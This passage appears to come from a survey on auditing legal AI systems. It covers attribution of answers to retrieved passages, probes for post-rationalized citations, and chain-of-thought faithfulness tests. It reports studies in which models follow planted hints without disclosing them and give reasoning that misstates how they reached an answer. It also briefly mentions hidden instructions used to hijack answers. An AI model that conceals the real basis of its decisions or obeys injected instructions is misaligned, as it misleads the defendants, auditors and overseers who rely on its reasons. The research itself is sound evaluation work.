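Counting citations can overstate a source's influence or miss it altogether, whether a judge or an LLM wrote the reasons. The American judges discussed precedents that had no detectable effect on their decisions, while most of the Chinese judges did not mention a precedent that apparently affected theirs. DeepSeek's published reasons for the hot-water refund cited the policy but omitted the past cases that had changed the result.

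This complicates the use of human judgments as a model for machine reasons. Posner argues that AI models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind them. A rubric such as LEGIT rewards a system for addressing the issues the court addressed, and therefore for matching that story. If defendants' characters influenced the original decisions, a system trained to predict outcomes could learn that influence and, like the judges, omit it from its reasons. GPT-4o did not respond to sympathy in this appeal, but it had not been trained specifically to predict court decisions.

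An auditor has to establish what legal authority a source has before judging whether its measured effect on the decision is too large or too small. If a precedent binds the court, changing its outcome should change the decision, so a label effect of zero would be a defect. If the written rules govern and past decisions carry no authority, as in the refund experiment, the label effect should be close to zero, and listing similar cases beside the decision may mislead the reader about its basis.

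People and models differ most in how easily a tester can examine a single decision. Each judge in the war crimes experiment decided the appeal once, with one defendant, so researchers can detect the influence of the defendant's character only by comparing groups of judges. They cannot tell which of the judges who ruled for Horvat would have ruled against Vuković. A model can decide the same file repeatedly with one line changed, as DeepSeek did with the hot-water request. A person affected by a model's decision could therefore obtain evidence about that decision, if the operator keeps the original input and allows the test.

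## Measuring which retrieved passage an answer depends on

When the tester removed the handbag case from the phone file, the charge stayed the same. A test that records only whether the output changed cannot distinguish a small effect from no effect. Testers can also use the model's next-word probabilities to measure how much less likely the original answer becomes when a passage is missing. Attribution by removal uses these differences to score each passage.

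### Scoring a removal

The simplest score, leave-one-out, comes from removing one passage at a time. Let *N* be the set of all retrieved passages, and let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the original answer when the input contains only the passages in *S*. The score of passage *i* is

LOOᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the average log-probability of the answer's words in place of *v*. In either form, the model only has to score an existing answer, which takes less computation than writing a new one.

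The removed unit can also be a sentence, including one from the case file rather than a retrieved source. In the second trace of the phone case, a tester could score the line about the man's earlier sentence for robbery, which the written reasons left out. Removal scores can therefore expose some failures of completeness, if the omitted material is in the input. *ContextCite* ran a similar test by hiding instructions in a document to hijack the answer. Its method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

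A passage's score depends on which words of the answer the tester scores. An average over the whole answer mixes the decision with its phrasing, so a passage can score highly because the model borrowed a sentence from it. Scoring only the charge at the end can miss a passage's effect on the earlier reasoning, because the method in *ContextCite* keeps everything the model wrote before the scored words. If the reasoning already states that bending back fingers is force against the person, "robbery" remains a likely next word after the tester removes the fingers case. The case may then get a low score only because it had its effect earlier in the reasoning. Having the model write a fresh answer from the altered input avoids this but takes more compute.

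### Two precedents for the same rule

Suppose two precedents both establish that pulling a phone out of a closed hand is robbery. The probability of a robbery conviction is 0.2 with neither precedent in the input and 0.9 with either or both. Removing one precedent leaves the other in place, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.7.

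Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the passages. Imagine adding the passages to the input one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the probability rises when passage *i* arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of passages that excludes *i*, and *n* is the number of passages. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in *S* come before *i*. Two precedents can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. The two values add up to the pair's full effect, 0.7.

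However, two authorities that support an answer only in combination get the same Shapley value. This can happen when a statute uses a term that only a guideline defines, as with the "huge" amount in the Hunan fraud case.

| | Either authority is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability with only one | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
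| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.35 | 0.35 |

An auditor who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell these situations apart, although they call for opposite advice on appeal. Defeating one authority brings the probability of conviction back to 0.2 if both are needed, but gains the defendant nothing if either is enough. Leave-one-out separates the two situations, but when either authority is enough it gives each a score of zero, which is also the score of a precedent with no influence. The auditor can report all four probabilities when there are only two authorities. For a longer list, the auditor can group the authorities that support the same proposition and remove one whole group at a time.

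Duplicates are common enough to distort real tests. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, asked four models questions about long documents such as company reports and research papers. One experiment used questions whose answer appeared in more than one place. When the researchers covered only the location that annotators had marked as the source, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct with the marked location covered but became wrong with all the copies covered, so a test of one location would have missed the dependence. The problem is not confined to small models, since GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the four. However, each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers.

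Yuan and colleagues point out that if two judgments contain the same sentence and the model cites one of them, removing either or both cannot show that the model used the one it cited. This may not matter to a defendant, since the decision depends on the same rule either way. It matters when the two judgments differ in authority, for example because a higher court has overruled one of them.

Yuan and colleagues also had a model look for the copies. Covering what it found had 78% of the additional effect of covering all the annotated copies. But the model missed nearly half of the pages that contained a copy, so an auditor of legal decisions would still need a lawyer to identify equivalent authorities.

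### Estimating scores from fewer runs

Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of passages, or 2ⁿ runs for n passages. That is 32 runs for the five past cases in a GLARE trace, 1,024 for ten passages and more than a quadrillion for 50. Leave-one-out needs only 11 runs for ten passages. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) approximate Shapley values with at most ten runs per document, and average many estimates from the same runs to reduce the error.

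A different approach is to fit a simple formula to a random sample of removals. The method in *ContextCite* keeps or drops each source at random, records the probability *p* of the original answer, and fits

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight *w*ᵢ is the source's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter to any one statement. When this holds, the method needs few runs; in one example, 32 were enough to score 98 sentences. *TokenShapley* reports a separate test on 1,000 general questions, in which *TokenShapley* (2025) gives the method an F1 score of 0.33 for finding the right sources with 8 runs, 0.405 with 64 and 0.412 with 256.

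C-LIME, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also fits a linear formula, but it removes only a few passages at a time. This keeps the altered inputs close to the original, which makes the scores more accurate for the case at hand but also makes equivalent precedents look unimportant. Suppose the two robbery precedents are among ten retrieved passages and the other eight have no effect. A tester who removes each passage once and each pair once gets 55 altered inputs, only one of which lacks both precedents. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives each precedent a score of about 0.08, compared with 0.35 when the tester removes passages freely. C-LIME's own sampling and weighting would change the number. If three precedents establish the same rule and the tester never removes more than two passages, all three get zero.

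A linear formula also cannot represent two sources that make each other redundant. When fitted to the four probabilities in the first situation above, it predicts 0.375 with neither precedent, although the true probability is 0.2. With both precedents, it predicts 1.075, which is impossible for a probability. The logarithmic scale in *ContextCite* rules out impossible values but still gives 0.38 with neither precedent. Testers can detect such errors by comparing the formula's predictions with the results of further removals.

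These calculations need the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers do not release. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead compare the wording of the answers before and after removing a passage. This works better for summaries than for verdicts, because a decision for robbery and one for snatching may differ by only a few words. A tester can also use a smaller model as a stand-in, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller stand-ins give scores less faithful to those of the target model.

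### Side effects of removal

Removing most of a model's sources may produce an input unlike any it receives in use. If the prompt tells the model to decide only from the precedents provided and to decline if they are insufficient, the model will probably decline once all the precedents are removed. The probability of its original answer will then drop sharply even if it had learned that answer in training, so the score reflects compliance with the prompt. Deleting single sentences can also leave phrases such as "this test" with nothing to refer to. A tester can replace the deleted text with an unrelated passage, but the added law may itself cause errors, as the irrelevant articles did in the preliminary study for LegalGraphRAG.

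One safeguard is to measure how often removing arbitrary text changes the answer. Yuan and colleagues covered random lines with the same total area as the real evidence, which changed only 4% to 10% of the correct answers. Auditors of a legal LLM could similarly delete irrelevant sentences about as long as the evidence.

Removing a precedent takes away both its facts and its outcome. These can have opposite effects on the answer, as they did in the refund experiments, so the removal score could be near zero even though both matter. Changing only the outcome or only the legal authority can separate influences that removal combines.

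### Influence and similarity in human rights cases

Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, applied C-LIME to 1,116 questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The questions come from a benchmark built from the Court's case-law guides and described in *AQuAECHR* (Weidinger, Santosh and colleagues, 2025). The reference answers consist of sentences from the guides and cite 7.8 paragraphs of judgments on average. GPT-3.5 wrote questions to match these answers. The questions ask about legal doctrine, for example why the defence should help decide which electronic data might be relevant for disclosure, so the models explain the law instead of deciding a case.

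For each question, a search program retrieved the ten passages closest in meaning, and two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, wrote answers with citations. C-LIME then scored each passage's influence on the answer, removing at most two passages at a time. These scores had practically no correlation with the passages' similarity to the question. Similarity also ranked the authoritative passages poorly. The paragraphs cited in the reference answers had an average rank of 37.4 among the 50 most similar passages, worse than the average of about 25.5 expected from a random order. Randl and colleagues found a related mismatch on general questions, where models often ignored the top-ranked document and relied on a lower-ranked one.

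Elganayni and Saleh then trained a small re-ranker, a model that reorders search results, to predict the influence scores. It picks 10 of the 50 most similar passages before the main model answers. They tested it only on questions that were not in its training data.

| How the system chose the ten passages | Citation support, Mistral (%) | Citation support, Llama (%) | Match with reference citations, Mistral (%) | Match with reference citations, Llama (%) |
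|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question | 74.8 | 72.8 | 54.7 | 50.3 |
| General re-ranker | 76.4 | 74.3 | 57.4 | 52.2 |
| Re-ranker trained on influence | 79.8 | 75.5 | 61.3 | 56.0 |

Training on influence scores raised citation support by 5.0 points for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama, compared with 1.7 and 1.5 for a general re-ranker without this training. Answer quality scores changed by less than half a point.

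Elganayni and Saleh call the first measure "citation faithfulness", but it is an entailment check, so it measures whether the cited passages support the answer. None of their six metrics measures whether the answers depend more on the cited passages after re-ranking. A model that answers from memory and adds citations afterwards would also score higher if the search gave it better passages to cite.

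A passage can also strongly influence an answer without being legally relevant. In one of Elganayni and Saleh's examples, a question about electronic data, eight of the ten retrieved passages concerned media freedom, apparently because they shared the words "criteria" and "disclosure". Mistral's answer then presented the criteria for balancing press freedom as criteria for disclosure in a criminal trial, so those passages evidently affected it. This suggests a problem with Elganayni and Saleh's argument that a passage on the right topic but the wrong doctrine gets a low score because the answer stays the same without it. Training a re-ranker on such scores could teach it to prefer these misleading passages.

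In this instance the re-ranker moved the most relevant paragraph, which came from *Sigurður Einarsson v. Iceland*, from eighth place to first, and the new answer opened with the right doctrine. But it put a paragraph about complaints against search engines second, and the new answer repeated that material too. Elganayni and Saleh acknowledge that their method may reinforce a model's existing biases and that legal experts still need to assess the results.

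Influence scores also vary between models. The scores for Mistral and Llama had a correlation of only 0.48, so an auditor cannot measure one model and apply the scores to another. Duplicate passages may also have affected the scores. Weidinger and colleagues had to deal with text that the Court's judgments copy verbatim from other documents. With at most two removals, C-LIME gives little or no credit to passages that repeat one another.

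### Moving a citation by planting words

Removal tests measure whether an answer depends on a passage. Wallat and colleagues designed a planting probe to test the citation itself, and used it on the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+. They took a short phrase from a cited statement in the model's answer, appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. In the phone case, a tester would copy a few words of the statement about snatching into the alley case and check whether the model now cites the alley case for that statement. The handbag case is still in the input, and the copied words are the only new reason to cite the alley case.

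Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was random. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, and Elganayni and Saleh repeat that summary. However, the figure measures how often the model cited altered passages in a test designed to elicit such citations. The share of ordinary citations that the model attached after the fact could be higher or lower.

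Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control, to allow for passages that the model would have cited anyway:

Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of general questions. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After they appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. With relevant but uncited passages, the attributable rate was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on the three datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on the fourth, which uses web pages.

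The control was essential when the answer already cited the altered passage for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the answer already cited, so in the control, without the planted words, the model cited the passage every time. After planting, it cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, counting any citation. Had there been no control, that rate would have looked like strong evidence of post-rationalization.

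The control does not explain why Khan and Bhuyan's main results are so far below 57%, because the control rate for relevant but uncited passages was zero, which left nothing to subtract. A more likely reason is that they allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the original. Command R+ could cite several passages for the same phrase and keep the original. Wallat and colleagues also counted only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase. Over all cases, 57% would become roughly 36% to 40%. The rest of the gap could come from the models, the prompts or the choice of phrase, and neither experiment separates these.

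A citation can move even when the model is citing faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan note that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. The probe also does not establish where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the passage with the closest wording, but only measurements of how the model generates citation markers could confirm this. Even a citation that stays in place may have been attached after the model produced the answer.

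The probe does establish that shared wording can lead a model to cite a passage. This is a particular risk in law, where courts repeat standard formulas. A dissent, a summary of the losing side's argument and the binding part of a judgment may all contain the same legal test in the same words.

### Training on correct answers

Systems such as MSR² learn mainly from a reward for reaching the correct outcome, which raises the question of whether this training also improves their citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared a base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using rewards for correct answers. The table gives the attributable rate for relevant but uncited passages.

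| Dataset | Base model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searches, although their developers had trained them to search.

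The result is plausible because a model that reaches the right answer earns the same reward whichever passage it cites. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing the model whenever its citation follows planted words. In a legal AI system, this penalty might make citations more robust to shared wording, but a model could avoid the penalty completely and still decide from memory.

All four models in this comparison are small, and the questions are general, with short factual answers. For the base model, the rate on web pages was less than a third of the lowest rate on Wikipedia, so the rate evidently varies with the type of text, and neither figure is a safe estimate for court judgments. A developer could measure the rate for a legal AI system directly at little cost, since Khan and Bhuyan ran all their tests on free cloud hardware.

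## Tests of whether the written reasoning produces the decision

When a language model names a charge, its input contains the case file, the retrieved passages and the reasoning it has written so far. The model chooses each new word based on all this text, so its written reasoning can influence the decision just as a retrieved precedent can. Researchers test whether it does by editing the reasoning to see if the decision changes, or by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning accounts for the effect on the decision.

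### How the tests work

Applied to the phone case, the main tests would look like this.

| Test | What the tester does | Result that counts against the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stops the chain after a few steps and asks for the charge at once | The charge is the same without the missing steps |
| Inserting an error | Replaces a step with a false one and lets the model continue | The charge is the same, and the model never mentions the error |
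| Paraphrasing | Rewords the steps without changing their meaning | The charge changes, so it depended on wording that a reader would think unimportant |
| Adding a hint | Adds a line that suggests a charge | The model switches to that charge, and the chain does not mention the line |
| Reversing the question | Asks whether robbery fits better than snatching, then whether snatching fits better than robbery | The model answers no both times, with plausible reasons |

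*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two early studies that tested whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, and found that models often followed this pattern to wrong answers without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the written reasoning short, paraphrased it and added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

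If a tester deletes a reasoning step and the answer stays the same, the step may still have influenced the original answer. Models often have several routes to the same answer, so another route can take over, much as one precedent can stand in for another. A changed answer is also ambiguous, since the edited chain may be unlike anything the model would have written itself, as Barez and colleagues warn.

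Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid editing altogether. They stop the chain after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step is then

P(original answer | chain including the step) − P(original answer | chain up to the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice writes, in nearly the same words, that it may have made a mistake. The chance of the original answer stayed the same after one of these steps but rose from about 52% to 94% after the other. In a legal chain, the method could locate the step at which robbery became the likely charge. This step would be similar to the commitment point that Sadhu and colleagues read from hidden states, but it would be found from the model's outputs. A chain of 100 steps needs 5,000 reruns.

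This measure also cannot distinguish a model that has solved a problem before it begins to write from one that reliably reasons its way to the same answer, because the model writes fresh reasoning in every rerun before it answers. Du and colleagues found that when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, used its thinking mode, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write, but it may only have reasoned reliably in each rerun. Cutting the chain short and asking for an immediate answer separates these two possibilities.

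### Hints and reversed questions

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question without a hint, then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

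Young also scored the reasoning chains with keyword rules and used a panel of three other models for unclear cases. The two methods gave different results for which hints models did not disclose.

| Hint | Acknowledged according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged according to keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
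| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate with one method and the highest with the other. The keyword rules accept any chain with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the judge model checks for signs that the reasoning relied on the opinion. A legal auditor would also have to choose between counting mentions and looking for reliance. For example, if the phone file includes a police recommendation to charge robbery, a chain might mention it in passing and then argue from the victim's grip. This would disclose the recommendation without acknowledging that it affected the decision.

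Acknowledgement rates from different studies are hard to compare. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and possibly a later version of the model. Neither study covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in the reasoning traces of about 87.5% of influenced runs and in the final answers of about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked for one of four options, so many final answers may not have called for any explanation. Either way, if the operator of a court system keeps only the final reasons, the most informative part of the record is lost.

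A hint test covers only the hint the tester planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A, and sampled ten answers to each question. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that they are in different hemispheres. It usually also answered no to the reversed question, but on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

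Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors followed that leaning. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls, although Arcuschin and colleagues found traces of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began.

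A defence lawyer could try the reversed question, since it takes little effort and needs no access to the model's workings. However, it only detects sensitivity to the form of the question. If the man's record pushes the model towards robbery, its answers will be that robbery fits better than snatching and that snatching does not fit better than robbery. These answers are consistent, so the test would miss the record's influence.

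### Inserted errors and the limits of reading

Most people who receive a chain of thought can only read it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single chain can be classified as faithful or unfaithful. Two specialists labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models. Of the 790 chains with a correct answer, they judged 185 (23%) unfaithful. Eleven detection methods were then compared against the labels. Judge models that read the whole chain usually did best, with F1 scores of up to 79.2. Inserting mistakes into the chain gave scores between 15.4 and 66.7, and worked best in mathematics, where each step usually depends on the previous one.

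This ranking favours the judge models, because the specialists also worked from signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. When Du and colleagues used resampling as the standard instead, judge models that read the chain were poor at picking out the steps that had changed the answer. A model trained for this task did well on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but recovered little of the available signal when the answer was correct. These chains were mathematical and came from small models, but the result still gives lawyers reason to doubt that they can find the decisive step by reading, particularly when they agree with the outcome.

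*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is an error-insertion test with 7,186 problems, of which 1,082 are multiple-choice questions asking for the best legal decision. For each problem, another model wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer. The testers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. An output counts as faithful if it meets two conditions. The model's position must stay coherent from reasoning to answer, with any change explained, and the inserted argument must change the position taken in the reasoning or the answer.

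Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Failures were most common in mathematics and code and less common in law, which Han and colleagues attribute to the greater room for argument in law. The better legal score may partly reflect models that are easy to persuade. Under the test's definition, a model passes if it accepts the flawed argument and follows it to the wrong answer. A model that openly refutes the argument and keeps its answer gets no credit, because the argument did not influence its answer.

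### Editing a checklist

Free prose is hard to test because nobody can say exactly how the answer should change when one sentence changes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the model first fills in a structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule then determines the answer, so any edit to the structure implies exactly one correct answer. This is the closest existing test of the explicit, modular reasoning in legal AI systems, although none of the tasks is legal.

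In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking eight statements true or false, and the grade should equal the number marked true. For one student, the model marked seven true and gave a 7. The testers changed one of the seven to false and put the edited list back into the model's output as if the model had written it. They kept the question and the student's answer the same and had the model add only the grade. It gave a 6, which matched the edited list. For another student, the model marked four statements true but gave a 6. When the testers replaced its list with the correct one, which had two statements marked true, it gave a 2.

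Let *m* be the structure that the model wrote, *y* its decision, and *C* the rule that turns a structure into a decision. An asterisk marks the version after the edit. Somov and colleagues measure

Initial consistency = share of cases in which *y* = *C*(*m*)

Strong faithfulness = share of cases in which *y* = *C*(*m*) and *y*\* = *C*(*m*\*)

The gap between them is the share of cases in which the decision matched the original structure but not the edited one. A reader of the original output would have noticed nothing wrong in these cases. The averages below cover all 12 models.

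| Task | Structure that the testers edited | Initial consistency, average (%) | Strong faithfulness, average (%) | Initial consistency, Qwen3-235B (%) | Strong faithfulness, Qwen3-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false checklist | 63 | 46 | 83 | 70 |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70 | 46 | 45 | 10 |
| Checking statements against a table | Formal query | 29 | 22 | 66 | 56 |
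| Predicting a program's output | Record of the program's variables | 46 | 23 | 74 | 16 |

Qwen3-235B, the largest model, has the largest gap on the programming task, at 58 points. The program remains in the input, so a model that can work out the result from the code does not need the edited record. Models also judged factual claims with an average accuracy of 82% without a checklist. Most of the larger models followed the edits fairly well in the chemistry task, where the grade is just a count of the items in the list. Somov and colleagues conclude that models use such structures as context that influences the answer but does not reliably determine it.

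Some of the gap has other causes. A model may use the edited list but miscount. In the fact-checking task, the instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but do not state how to combine the answers, so it must infer the rule from worked examples. The original evidence also stays in the input and contradicts the edited list. It is sensible for a model to follow the evidence over a false entry, even though its verdict then does not depend on the list.

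Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applies the rule for them. Each model only had to pass its structure to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the decision. In most cases the gap fell below three points, which they take as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. But the tool also prevents a model from ignoring its structure when deciding, so the experiment cannot show how common each fault was.

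Stronger instructions had much less effect. When one prompt told Qwen-3 8B to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training the same model on examples of following edited structures raised strong faithfulness on chemistry grading to 73%. On factual claims, this training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left strong faithfulness at 29%. A developer who saw only the accuracy could easily assume that the model was making better use of its checklist.

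Models tended to follow edits that introduced errors into a correct structure more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the corrections involve cases the model had already got wrong, which are probably harder. Following corrections less often is still a problem for human oversight, since a judge or clerk who corrects an entry in a model's checklist wants the decision to change accordingly.

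All 12 models are open, and the testers switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. A current reasoning model might follow a checklist more closely, or detect the edit and reject it.

### The same test on a comparison of charges

GLARE's charge comparison is free prose, but a developer could have the model fill in a checklist first, like the yes-or-no questions that LegalGraphRAG uses for fraud. A simplified list for the phone case would have three questions:

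1. Did the man take another person's property for himself?
2. Did he take it openly, by sudden force on the object?
3. Did he use violence or coercion against the person?

Under the rule, yes to questions 1 and 3 means robbery, yes to 1 and 2 with no to 3 means snatching, and yes to 1 alone means theft. Suppose the model's answers are yes, yes, no and it outputs snatching. The tester changes the third answer to yes, puts the list back into the model's output, and asks only for the charge. If the model still outputs snatching, the charge did not depend on that answer.

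But the file still describes only a tug, so the model may have kept the legally correct charge. To settle this, the tester can prepare a second file in which the man bends back the woman's fingers, then run all four combinations many times.

| | List records no violence | List records violence |
|---|---|---|
| File describes a tug | Snatching | Robbery if the charge follows the list, snatching if it follows the file |
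| File describes bent fingers | Snatching if the charge follows the list, robbery if it follows the file | Robbery |

The two cells in which the list and the file disagree are the informative ones. A useful control would change the second answer while the third is yes. The rule still gives robbery in that case, so a different output would mean that the model reacts to edits in general. If the reasoning were in prose, the tester would also have to change every later sentence that repeats the edited finding, or the chain would contradict itself.

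If the charge depends on the case file and not on the list of answers, correcting an answer does not help the defendant. The test works only where a rule determines the charge from those answers. It cannot examine how the model decided that a tug on a phone is not violence against the person, the point on which lawyers would disagree.

### Whether a chain can serve as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning chain alone is not enough to explain a decision. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the chain must disclose every critical cause (though not necessarily every internal calculation), and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. The second condition corresponds to dependence and the third to completeness.

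Barez and colleagues argue that a language model processes information along many paths at once, so a chain of thought, which is a single line of text, can describe at most some of them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined a rough estimate with remembered sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues worry that sound-looking legal reasoning may hide biases from the training data.

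They also found that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 built a method or safety argument on the assumption that the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. In law and finance, 3 of 13 papers did so, but that sample is too small for a reliable percentage. The overall figure is an estimate because GPT-4o did the initial sorting from excerpts.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A chain may leave out the hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. They separate the two with mediation analysis, which mixes inputs and chains from different runs. With the man's record in place of their hint, the calculation is

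Direct effect = P(robbery | file with the record, chain written without it) − P(robbery | file without the record, chain written without it)

Indirect effect = P(robbery | file without the record, chain written with it) − P(robbery | file without the record, chain written without it)

The indirect effect is the part of a suggestion's influence on the answer that passes through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of general questions and found that a professor's suggestion had a clear indirect effect, even when the written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion.

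On this defense, the decision depends on the written chain, but the chain may leave out some of what produced the decision. In the second trace of the phone case, the record might lead the model to write that the man overcame the woman's grip by force, and that sentence might then lead the model to choose robbery. Every step would affect the charge, but the defendant would still not learn why the model described a tug as force.

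Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each chain many times. Given 16 attempts, Gemma-3-4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while two other small models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference for these models. The judge model that detected mentions was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. A mention in another run is useful to an auditor, but a defendant normally receives only one set of reasons, which would still omit the hint.

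A stronger reply to the sceptics is that some tasks are too long for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results and reading them back, so the answer depends on the chain. Barez and colleagues accept this, but add that a model's answer may depend on its chain in one case and not in another. They also note that meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, can improve performance on some tasks, so the benefit of a longer chain does not always come from its content. They conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

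A model can decide early and still depend on the rest of its reasoning. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment on LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in the words of its answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA usually settled on a verdict within the first few passes, but its accuracy fell to 57.3% when it was given corrupted justifications, so the verdict still depended on the written reasons.

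Another objection is that the standard is too strict, since human judges also rationalise. Barez and colleagues answer that researchers can inspect and test a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person, so they have less excuse for taking its reasons on trust.

### What kind of task a legal decision is

Choosing a charge in a routine case probably does not require written reasoning. PLJP's classifier shortlists charges without writing reasons, and a modern language model has seen many descriptions of theft and fraud. Such cases resemble the fact-checking task, in which models could usually reach the verdict directly and often ignored the edited checklist. A long written comparison of charges may therefore read well but have little effect on which charge the model chooses.

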